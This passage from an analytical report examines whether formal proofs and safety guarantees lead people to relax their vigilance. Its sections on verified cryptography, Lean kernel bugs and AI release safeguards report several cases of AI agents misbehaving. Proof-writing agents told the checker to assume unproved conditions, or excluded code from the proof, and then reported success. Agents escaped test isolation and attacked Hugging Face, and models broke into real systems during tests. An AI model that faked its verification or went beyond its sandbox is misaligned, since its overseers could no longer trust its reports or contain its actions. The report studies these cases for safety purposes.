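One small experiment is not enough to establish this. With 80 people, the data are compatible with effects from very small (about 0.1 standard deviations) to large (about 1). The researchers gave the thrill-seeking questionnaire only once, after fitting the equipment. If chance had put more thrill-seekers in the helmet group, both the questionnaire and the game would have shown a difference, so the two results do not independently support each other.

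The helmet group also probably did not behave recklessly. A balloon survives n presses with probability (128 − n)/128, so a player who always aims for n presses and earns one unit per press will bank n(128 − n)/128 units on average. That average is 23.5 units for 31 presses, 27.5 for 40, and a maximum of 32 for 64. Both groups pressed too few times to maximize their earnings, but the helmet group came closer. The game therefore does not show that people wearing helmets ignore dangers they should avoid, though more risk-taking could be harmful in a control room that already runs close to its limits.

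Nobody in Gamble and Walker's experiment rode a bicycle, and they say that a change in behaviour need not cancel a helmet's benefit. The Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute's *Study blames bicycle helmets for risk compensation* (2016) nevertheless presented the experiment as an accusation against helmets.

Gamble and Walker describe different results from experiments on actual cycling by Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg, who had people ride downhill with and without a helmet. People who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it, but those who normally didn't wear one did not speed up when they put one on. Gamble and Walker suggest this may be because those cyclists knew they were riding both with and without a helmet. Buyers and operators would also know about a proof, so the cycling experiments resemble their situation more closely in this respect.

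### Warnings, practice and experience of failure

Warning people about over-reliance may not prevent it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reviews evidence on complacency and on automation bias, in which people miss a problem because a decision aid does not mention it, or follow the aid when it is wrong. Both occur in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not eliminate complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

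A sentence in the manual about the limits of a proof is therefore unlikely to keep staff alert, just as Volvo's reminders did not keep drivers alert. It could still be worth including because it may work better for a manager deciding whether to install a controller on a different grid. The manager has time to read it and does not have to stay vigilant for hours.

Experience of failure looks more promising than instruction. In the flight simulation, people whose automation kept switching between more and less reliable remained better at catching its mistakes. A company cannot sensibly make its real controller unreliable, but it can simulate failures in drills. None of the meta-analysis's 18 experiments trained people this way, so they do not show whether drills would reduce the lumberjack effect.

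### An experiment with a proof as the treatment

These experiments concern equipment that made people feel safe and automation that they came to rely on through use. None involved telling anyone about a proof.

Researchers could build a simulated control room and give every participant the same grid controller, with the same record and failures. One group would learn only that, according to extensive tests, the controller overloads a line with probability at most one in a million per hour in normal conditions. A second group would get the same figure and learn that engineers have proved it. A third would also get a plain account of the proof's assumptions and the hazards it leaves out. A fourth would hear that an official body has approved the figure, with no mention of a proof. This last group is needed because, as the robot study suggests, people may respond to authority of any kind.

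Researchers have to give every group the same risk figure. A group told of a lower risk would have good reason to check less, and researchers might mistake that for an effect of the word "proved". But a proof and a series of tests should not make people equally confident in the same figure, so researchers could also ask participants how likely they think an overload is, and see whether the groups still behave differently when their estimates match.

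The simulator could measure several kinds of response at once:

| What researchers record | What a change after hearing of the proof could indicate |
|---|---|
| How often staff check line currents, and whether they notice a faulty sensor | Over-reliance on the controller |
| How often staff check voltages, and whether they notice a voltage fault | Spillover |
| Whether staff leave the controller on when demand exceeds the stated range | Use outside the domain |
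| How much spare line capacity staff keep | Risk compensation |

Participants should attend several sessions over some weeks, because early behaviour can be misleading, as it was in the Volvo trial. Failures should also be rare, because frequent ones would teach people to be suspicious. Each person will then have only one or two chances to miss a failure, so the experiment will need many participants.

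Suppose staff who do not know of the proof catch 80 per cent of faults. Researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 70 per cent among staff who do know of it, at the usual standard of statistical significance. Even a fall of this size would add little to the risk of overloads. The share of faults missed would rise by half, from 20 to 30 per cent. If r rose in proportion in the original grid example, from 1 to 1.5 in a thousand, the total risk would rise from 2 to 2.5 in a million per hour, still far below the 11 in a million before the new controller.

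Even a small loss of care about hazards outside the proof can cancel the proof's safety benefit. In the earlier example, where overloads made up a fifth of blackout risk, the break-even point was 25 per cent growth in the remaining risk. For voltage faults, operators would reach that point if they missed 25 per cent of them instead of 20 per cent. An experiment would need about 1,090 people in each group to detect that change. No country could spare that many licensed grid operators, so researchers would have to use students for the main experiment and check the results on a few professional crews.

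An experiment on code review would be cheaper to run. An AI coding agent could supply a program with a proof that one part of it works correctly, for instance that it always sorts a list properly. Researchers would plant mistakes in other parts, such as the code that handles passwords. All the reviewers would see the same program, but only some would learn of the proof. If those reviewers found fewer of the planted mistakes in the same amount of time, that would be direct evidence of spillover from a proof. If they found as many or more, perhaps because they spent less time on the sorting code, the proof would have helped them focus on the parts that still needed review.

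## Flaws found in formally verified software

Formal verification means proving that a program satisfies its specification. Reviewers have found many real mistakes, rather than planted ones, in verified programs. Reports of these mistakes show which assumptions fail in practice, and so what contributes to q, the probability that an assumption of the proof is false. Many of the reports concern cryptography, where programs are short, published standards specify exactly what they should compute, and one wrong step can expose private messages.

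### A security proof for Wi-Fi

WPA2 protected most Wi-Fi networks for more than a decade. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms to each side who the other is. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven still found a way to read encrypted WPA2 traffic.

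A device starts using the key after the third message. It encrypts each packet with the key and a nonce, a number that it must never use twice with the same key. It generates nonces by counting upwards. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it resends the third, and the device reinstalls the key and restarts the count. An attacker who blocks the fourth message can therefore make the device encrypt two packets with the same key and nonce, and comparing those packets can reveal their contents.

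The 2005 proof still held, since the attacker never learned the key and could not pose as either side in the handshake. But its model left out key installation, so the proof did not cover what happens when a device installs the same key twice. Cryptographers had separately proved the encryption method secure, provided no nonce repeats. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, said at the time that people had studied the two parts in isolation and that apparently nobody had looked closely at how they fitted together. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger modelled them together, including resent messages and nonce counters, and proved that the repaired protocol resists the attack.

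The flaw had been in the standard for 13 years. The proof may have discouraged people from looking for it, but Green blamed the closed meetings where engineers write such standards and the trouble outsiders have getting copies. The delay alone is not evidence that the proof made anyone careless.

### Thirteen flaws in two libraries

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), the most detailed recent study of flaws in verified software, describes thirteen vulnerabilities, again including repeated nonces, in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries of encryption routines. Both came from the Paris firm Cryspen, and the messaging app Signal relies on code from both. Cryspen promoted libcrux as verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance", according to *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (Symbolic Software, 2026), a post from Kobeissi's own firm, which audits cryptographic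 software. Nine of the flaws were in code that no proof covered, and four were in specifications or proofs.

The nonce flaw was in unproved code. hpke-rs counts the messages in a session and uses the count to make each nonce. It stored the count in 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion messages the count silently went back to zero and the nonces began to repeat. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* explains that an attacker could then forge messages or recover their contents, depending on the cipher.

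How much this matters depends on how long a session lasts. At a thousand messages a second, one session would take 50 days to reach the limit. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that firmly supports Kobeissi, suggests that servers as busy as Google's could reach it in ten seconds. That figure appears to combine traffic from many sessions, each of which would have its own count.

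Another of the flaws was in the specification for ML-KEM, a standard method of agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 into d bits. To decompress a value y, a program multiplies it by 3329/2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers do the rounding by adding half the divisor before they divide, which gives

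(3329 · y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down

For decompression, the libcrux specification added 1,664 instead of 2^(d−1). Half of 3,329, rounded down, is 1,664, which is the right number to add for compression because compression divides by 3,329. With d = 4 and y = 1, the specification gave 312 instead of the standard's 208.

Symbolic Software writes that the two disagree on every input at the five values of d it lists. This is true for four of them, but at d = 11 the wrong constant changes the result for only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs. The error is real either way, and anyone can confirm it with a calculator.

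The libcrux program decompressed correctly, but its specification was wrong. Any attempt to prove that the two matched should have failed and exposed the mistake. However, the build settings made the proof tool accept the relevant module without checking it, and the error lasted from August 2024 until February 2026.

The same thing happened with a false statement in another ML-KEM proof. The statement put 12-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,095, within the range of a single bit. The module was slow to check, so the default settings skipped it, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned on the full check. A status table in the project's documentation nevertheless listed the module as proved correct, while a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax".

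### Five kinds of boundary failure

Kobeissi sorts such flaws into five types, which Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of the paper, sets out. Each has a rough equivalent in the grid example:

| Where the flaw lies | In a cryptographic library | In a grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the hardware | A processor instruction behaves differently from the model in the proof | A sensor rounds its readings in a way the model omits |
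| Code that calls the proved parts | It omits a required check or mishandles an error | A program passes on a demand forecast without checking that it is in range |
| Scope of the specification | The specification is consistent but omits something that users need | The proof limits current and ignores voltage |
| Code that joins the proved parts | It runs steps in the wrong order or uses the wrong variable | Two correct instructions go to each other's batteries |
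| The specification or proof itself | A constant is wrong, or nobody ran the check | The specification gives the wrong limit for a line |

In the first four cases, the proof can be correct. More proofs of the same kind would not have helped, though testing or a careful reading might have. The last type is more troubling because it undermines the part people consider settled.

Kobeissi also compared these libraries with the proved parts of Amazon's cryptographic library. The same types of failure arise in both, but Amazon handles them better. According to Red Sky Alliance, Amazon's engineers claim proofs only for portions of the library, run the proofs automatically after every code change, and keep machine-readable records of what they have proved for which processors. They also publish restrictions that a casual user might not expect. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, a paper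 on some of Amazon's proofs, explains that these proofs cover only fixed input sizes, which the team chose to exercise every branch of the code.

This compares working habits, not how often the two libraries fail, and Kobeissi was in a quarrel with one of the two developers. But the habits take little effort compared with the proofs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes two more, from proofs for the widely used library SymCrypt. The team marks in the source code where the proofs begin and end, which would help with flaws in surrounding code. It also tests its model of special processor instructions against real processors, which would help with flaws in the hardware model.

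### The maintainers' account

A week after Kobeissi's first post, Cryspen's co-founder replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that verification rules out whole classes of error in the code it covers but guarantees nothing about the rest. Parts of libcrux had no proofs, he explained, and users also had to trust the compiler, the proof tools and the system libraries. He described libcrux as young and not yet ready for general release, and asked people to talk to its developers before relying on it. He also admitted writing one of the bugs himself, in a fallback routine that the machines he tested on never used.

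His best evidence is the record of HACL\*, an older library that he helped to develop and that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified code, which a tool turns into 135,000 lines for the computer to run. About 1,800 lines of unproved connecting code adapt the result to different machines. Over nine years of use, the developers twice found bugs in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. Users found bugs in the connecting code more often.

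The connecting code is one seventy-fifth the size of the generated code, so if it had more than two bugs, it had more than 75 times as many per line as the generated code. Proofs probably don't account for the whole difference, because code that deals with the quirks of particular machines is easy to get wrong and hard to test. The count also comes from one of the library's developers and omits undiscovered bugs. Even so, two known specification errors in nine years is a very good record for software of this kind.

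*cross checking post quantum kem part 2* reports about ten million independent test runs in which libcrux and other ML-KEM programs received the same inputs and always produced the same outputs. Such tests are good at catching arithmetic errors, but they would miss a counter that fails after 4.3 billion messages, and they cannot reveal an error in the specification if the program itself is correct.

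### The claim that verified code had no bugs

Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and that he would be very interested to hear of one. Symbolic Software responded by citing the decompression error, the false statement about 12-bit numbers, and a missing step in the specification of ML-KEM encryption. It later reported that a specification for ML-DSA, a digital signature standard, multiplied a number by itself instead of by another number.

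Taken literally, Bhargavan's statement is consistent with the three ML-KEM findings, because the running code was correct in each case. But that depends on what counts as verified. If nobody had run the check, the modules had no proof that could have missed anything, and the mistake was to list them as proved. Bhargavan wrote that every change had to pass a fresh check of all the code before the developers accepted it, which is hard to reconcile with the build settings that Symbolic Software describes. A user who relied on the status table would have overestimated the assurance the library offered, but would not have decompressed any numbers incorrectly as a result.

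Kobeissi then examined hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's code into a form suitable for proof. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* describes five small programs that he wrote to exploit differences between the translation and the original. Three passed the full proof check despite their security gaps. In one, the translated program stops if a sum becomes too large, but the version that users run continues with a wrong number. The programs show that a completed check can cover less than it seems to, though they were demonstrations and not flaws in anyone's product. Kobeissi accepts that hax does what it claims for simple code with precise specifications.

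By then the two sides were in open dispute. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes, accused it of bad faith and then adopted the same fixes under the name of Cryspen's chief executive. GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026) reproduces a late-February version of Cryspen's security notice, which credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the issues. Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* excerpts a report by The Register in which one critic questioned whether Kobeissi had acted proportionately or in good faith. According to flyingpenguin, Bhargavan told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

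Kobeissi's firm had something to gain from finding flaws and Cryspen had something to lose, so neither is a neutral judge of how serious the flaws were. The technical findings depend less on trust because they can be checked against the public code. The quarrel also caused a practical problem. Programmers rely on public notices to learn that they need a repaired version, and notices for some of the flaws did not appear in the main database for the programming language Rust until late March.

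In June Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering into a separate company (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026), and Kobeissi's paper now uses the new company's name. Meanwhile, a different group, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, used AI agents to prove security properties of Signal's main library, down to the machine instructions (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026). The proofs run to 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. That is far less for reviewers to check than the proofs, though it is still a lot to read.

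### A proof that left out the error

Other cases from 2026 are less contentious, and each shows one kind of failure more clearly. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs. A proof tool confirmed 49,280 conditions, but the software still contained defects.

In one program, an agent put two values in the wrong order when combining several into a key for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered the order. The opening exchange with another SSH program, OpenSSH, also appeared to work, but the first encrypted message came out as nonsense. If the agent had also written the program at the other end, it might have made the same mistake there, and the two programs would have exchanged messages with no sign of the error.

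Another defect was in FrodoKEM, an encryption method that comes in several sizes. The agent's code packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. The code passed the standard tests for that size, and only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the error. Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the specification seems to have been too narrow rather than wrong, since he says the tool had proved only that FrodoKEM would not fail while running, for instance by reading outside its memory. His description better fits the two specification bugs in HACL\*, where the developers had proved that the code matched a mistaken specification.

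The agents also cheated. When one could not prove some conditions for ML-KEM, it inserted commands telling the tool to assume them, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded stretches of code from the proof instead. The effect was similar to that of the skipped modules in libcrux, though those were apparently skipped to save time. In both cases, someone who read only the final report would have believed that code had been proved when it had not.

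Even with these problems, the method needed only about six hours of human supervision for FrodoKEM, compared with roughly six weeks for a junior programmer who wrote and proved a comparable version. If proofs become this easy to obtain, far more products will have them, and checking specifications will be a larger share of the work.

### A hardware model as optimistic as the programmer

*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine with a proof that no input can crash it. The proof covers every instruction of the compiled program, so it does not depend on the compiler. But it does depend on a model of the processor and the operating system, and that model turned out to be wrong in two places.

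The engine writes new machine code while it runs. Some processors keep copies of recent instructions in a cache and may keep using the old copies unless the program has them cleared. SafeJIT requested this but never checked that the request had succeeded. The original model had no cache, so the proof could not reveal this error. The model also placed all memory at low addresses, although some systems can use much higher ones. SafeJIT stored only 48 bits of each address, so it would have cut off the top bits of a longer one and gone to the wrong place in memory.

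About 200 deliberately hostile programs had exposed neither problem. Ebner then asked an AI agent built on a different model to look for unrealistic assumptions, and it found both within minutes. After he corrected the model of the computer, the proof of the old code failed, and the failure showed which lines needed repair.

An AI agent programmed SafeJIT, and the model of the computer relied on the same assumptions as the agent. This danger is general, because people tend to leave out of a model whatever they didn't think of when they wrote the program. Ebner concludes that the trusted parts deserve as much review as the code. The case is also evidence for the value of proofs, since the failed proof showed exactly where the problem was, while correcting an assumption on paper shows only that something might be wrong.

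### A flaw beneath a verified program

A program can also fail because of the software it runs on. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a test of lean-zip, a file compression program. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, and proved that any data under a gigabyte comes back unchanged after compression and decompression. The blogger had another AI agent run the program on malformed files. In nearly 106 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code.

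It did find one in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program needs in order to run. Before reading data, the runtime reserves space for it, plus 24 bytes for its own records. If a file's stated size is 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum is too large to store and wraps round to 23, much as the message counter in hpke-rs wrapped round to zero. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read far more data into that space. A 156-byte file triggered the fault, which was present in every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

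The agent also crashed lean-zip's archive header parser, which nobody had verified. A file with a false size in its header made the parser try to allocate more memory than the machine had. This flaw affected one program, and the developers could easily have avoided it by checking the stated size against the real one. The runtime flaw affected many more programs, and lean-zip's developers could have verified every line of their own code without finding it.

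### False proofs that Lean accepted

Formal verification also depends on the program that checks the proofs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent proof that the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, is false. He produced it with the help of AI to exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects proofs.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian-links, quotes at length from a postmortem on the website of Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect. Lean gives every expression a type, such as "whole number" or "list", and should reject any expression in which the types don't fit. In one kind of definition, the kernel lost track of certain parameters before checking them. Someone could hide a badly typed expression there to prove a false statement, and from that prove anything. Lean's ordinary interface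 does check these parameters, so only a program that sent its definitions straight to the kernel could exploit the bug.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the example to a short proof and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day. They have since made the bug a standing test for other proof checkers (Lean, *Test "nested-unused-param"*).

Kumar's false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one, and the proof exploited both. The part of the proof that the kernel failed to inspect contained an expression designed to get past the old nanoda. This weakens the case for a second checker as a safeguard, because a person can search for a proof that passes both checkers, and an AI system can keep trying until something works. Two checkers that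 each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand would both accept only one in a million if their errors were unrelated and nobody selected proofs in this way. Kumar thought the overlap in timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI had seen a report of nanoda's bug.

Lean (2026) reports another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of an OpenAI model and the developers repaired on 22 July. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bogus proof that relied on a fault outside the kernel, in how Lean splits up text. All of these bugs take deliberate effort to exploit, so they give little reason to doubt proofs that people wrote in good faith. They matter more for proofs from AI agents, given what Philipp's agents did when they could not prove something honestly. In the Lean (2026) release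 notes, the developers advise anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to keep both checkers up to date.

### Failure rates and reviewers' attention

None of these reports can supply a value for q, because people write about verified programs that fail in interesting ways and nobody counts the proofs whose assumptions have held. Kobeissi found nine flaws in unproved code and four in specifications or proofs, but these counts do not give a failure rate for either, because that would require knowing how much of each there was and how hard he looked.

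The closest thing to a fair comparison comes from compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and others at the University of Utah ran the same randomly generated programs through a range of C compilers, and every compiler sometimes produced wrong code. In CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, they found errors only in parts the proof didn't cover, despite spending six years of computer time looking for errors in the rest. Because the other compilers were tested the same way, this is good evidence that proofs remove errors and that the remaining ones are concentrated at the verification boundary.

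The compiler test, though, measured the software and not how carefully people used it. The missing checks in hpke-rs may be spillover, with developers neglecting the surrounding code because they had proved the core, but young libraries without any proofs have missing checks too. To tell whether the proof contributed, researchers would have to compare the unproved parts of verified libraries with similar code in unverified ones. Bhargavan describes the opposite effect, in which a proof frees reviewers to concentrate on whatever it leaves out.

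The test of lean-zip contains a hint of over-reliance. The blogger first removed the proofs and documentation, because an AI agent that knew the code "had no bugs" might give up early. The precaution was sensible, but it left untested whether the agent would have given up. Running the same test on a second copy with the proofs left in would have been a small version of the code-review experiment.

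One group of developers openly says that proofs let them do something they would otherwise avoid. In November 2026, Verified Garbage (2026) announced an experimental cryptographic library that AI had written entirely in assembly language, which is fast but hard for people to review. The developers say they can make the code as sophisticated as they like for speed, because the proofs ensure that it is safe. This is risk compensation in the economist's sense, and it may be reasonable, since the proofs cover the errors that make assembly dangerous. But it makes the library more dependent on its models of six processor families. If one of those models contained a mistake like SafeJIT's missing cache, reviewers would find the consequences harder to spot in highly optimised assembly than in the plainer code it replaced.

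## Deployment decisions that rested on a safety guarantee

The developers of the assembly library wrote down that an assurance persuaded them to take a risk, but companies rarely do this. Accident inquiries and AI developers' release rules provide some further evidence. In the best-documented cases, people relied on an engineering analysis, a good record in another setting or safeguards that had passed tests, rather than on a formal proof. They still had to decide, as people relying on a proof must, how far to extend the use of something that seemed safe under certain conditions.

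### The loss of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course on its first flight and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement, which ran practically the same software as those on the older Ariane 4. One routine failed because a number related to horizontal velocity was too large to convert into the required integer. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error, so the back-up unit stopped, and the active one stopped about a twentieth of a second later. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

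Engineers had already looked for errors of this kind. They wanted to use no more than 80 per cent of the unit's computing capacity, so they did not protect every conversion. They identified seven variables that might cause an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, reasoning that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small enough. This was true of the velocity variable on Ariane 4, whose path in the first 40 seconds kept the value well below the limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

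It was reasonable to rely on a safety analysis for Ariane 4 to leave out a precaution that seemed unnecessary and save computing capacity. The serious mistake was applying the conclusion to Ariane 5. The project's partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the specification for the inertial reference units, and nobody tested the units on that path. In 1992 the project also decided to simulate the units in tests of the whole flight control system. The inquiry board accepted the technical reasons for this, but saw a definite risk in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the units. A ground test with signals that imitated Ariane 5's path would have exposed the fault.

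On Ariane 4, the routine let launch crews restart the countdown quickly after a late hold instead of spending 45 minutes or more on realignment. They had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the routine, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The Board presumed that engineers had thought it unwise to change something that worked well.

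The reuse was therefore probably based more on Ariane 4's good record than on the analysis of the seven variables. That analysis was also much weaker than a machine-checked proof. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data in it, so its conclusion was right for Ariane 4 for a reason the engineers had not properly examined. A proof that the conversion could never fail would have needed an explicit upper limit on the variable. Someone could have compared that limit with Ariane 5's flight path, though the partners had agreed to leave out the flight-path data needed for the comparison.

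The Board recommended that engineers state every restriction on the use of such equipment, and that reviewers consider the substance of an argument instead of checking that verification was done. Both recommendations would suit a company buying a controller that comes with a safety proof.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar argument by Boeing, which told regulators that a subsystem's successful performance on a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it on the 737 MAX airliner. The airliner's version worked differently in important ways that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. The paper presents this as a case of business pressure. As with most decisions of this kind, it is unclear whether Boeing believed the tanker's record showed the subsystem was safe or only used it to justify something it wanted to do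 anyway.

### A research programme that aims at wider use

Some people who develop safety proofs want them to lead to wider use of AI. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. Its current thesis, from May 2026, describes a future in which people can trust AI in "domains that today require human-in-the-loop oversight at every step", and in which the AI works faster and over larger systems than a human team could. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, counts useful applications that people don't adopt for lack of trust as a loss, alongside the security incidents they fail to prevent.

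This aim is reasonable, since people gain by relying on a proof if it does a better job than a tired person checking each step. In the grid example, though, removing the attentive staff could easily push r past the break-even point of about one in a hundred unless something replaced them.

The thesis proposes replacements for the lost supervision, including a monitor, a backup controller, and tools to help people find hidden assumptions in a specification. It also covers how a regulator or buyer can check that a proof applies to the system in front of them, which is the check that Ariane 5 lacked. These are all still research goals, so nobody can say how much of the lost supervision they would make up for.

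In 2024 the programme also had a more restrictive aim. It hoped to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that verifies what the AI does, by showing that frontier AI could be economically valuable in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Under that plan, an AI system without a guarantee would not have been deployed.

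In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then directed the Safeguarded AI programme, said that each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. A specialised team to develop machine-learning methods for the programme no longer seemed worth the money, because many of those capabilities would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work to its mathematical toolkit. It later cancelled a planned funding round for physical systems and focused mainly on cybersecurity. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

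ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a further reason for the change: events had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Developers released such systems without waiting for mathematical guarantees. The lack of a proof evidently hadn't restrained them, so a proof would have done little to make them less cautious. Grid operators, by contrast, wait for evidence before they hand over control.

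The turn to cybersecurity probably reduces the danger of risk compensation without removing it. Dalrymple's leading example is a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Operators of these systems already use the internet for communications that once went through dedicated wires, so a better firewall makes existing connections safer and need not take over anyone's job. There is also good evidence that such software can work, since verified components in an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, held up under sustained attack by testers, even on a manned helicopter. But a water company with a verified firewall might connect pumps that it would otherwise have kept offline.

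### Safeguards as a condition of release

Leading AI developers have rules that tie the release of a model to its safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 rules, described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, define two levels of dangerous capability. Models at the High level must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before deployment, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. Such a rule permits a release once the company considers the safeguards good enough.

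Permission to deploy can come quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on a model called Astra because it might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. Two days later, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed, with much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

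Anthropic's releases show the link between safeguards and exposure more clearly. In April 2026 the company limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It said it hoped to offer such capabilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

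The new safeguards were separate AI systems that detected risky requests and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called them "robust enough for a general release". Outsiders invited to break them had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal way round them, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Three days after the release, the US government ordered the company to suspend access. Anthropic restored it around the end of the month with a further safeguard. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, in over 99 per cent of cases, this safeguard blocks the technique that had prompted the order. The earlier testing had supported Anthropic's first judgement but had not ruled out a serious weakness.

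In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) states that Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer it to all users. Because the two versions have the same capabilities, the difference in access is good evidence that safeguards affect how widely Anthropic deploys a model.

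It does not follow that the safeguards raised total risk. Suppose the risk of serious misuse is 1 unit if only approved organisations have the model, 3 if the public also has a version with safeguards, and 100 if the public has it without them. The public release then triples the risk compared with restricted access, and cuts it by 97 per cent compared with an unprotected release. The right comparison is with what the company would have done if it had no safeguards. If p is the probability that it would have kept the model restricted, the expected risk without safeguards is

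1 · p + 100 · (1 − p)

This is greater than 3 unless p is above 0.98, so with these invented numbers the safeguards almost certainly help. If weaker safeguards left the public release at a risk of 50, they would do harm at any p above about 0.5. Judging whether an assurance has backfired therefore requires estimating both how well it works and how the company would have behaved without it.

### Tests that relied on isolation

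Developers also rely on isolation when they test models for dangerous abilities. Asking a model to attack computer systems is acceptable only if the model cannot reach any real ones. OpenAI was running a test of this kind in July 2026 when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company described the setting as "a highly isolated environment", according to TechCentral.ie, with safeguards meant to keep the models off the internet. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

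Nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. His explanation makes the lapse weaker evidence of over-reliance, because he did not blame excessive trust in the isolation. But monitoring matters most when isolation fails, and the lack of monitoring left r higher than it needed to be.

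OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the July incident and the early evidence about Astra as the two reasons for strengthening the company's precautions. OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. It now requires new monitoring when training its most capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost. Because of that added cost, a company with a proof that its test environment was sealed would have a strong financial reason to switch the monitoring off.

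In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The testers' confidence in the isolation did harm by making the test seem acceptable and by leading them to give the models a false statement that made an attack look harmless.

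Neither company had a formal proof that its environment was isolated. In Anthropic's case, and in OpenAI's as Kang and Kim describe it, a proof about the intended environment would not have helped, but automatically comparing that environment with the real one before each test might have helped.

In both cases, people did something riskier than they realised because they trusted a boundary. The cases do not show that this trust was unreasonable given what the testers knew. They also do not show how often similar tests go well, since companies have little reason to publish reports on tests in which the isolation held.

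### Why the risk from Anthropic's models was low

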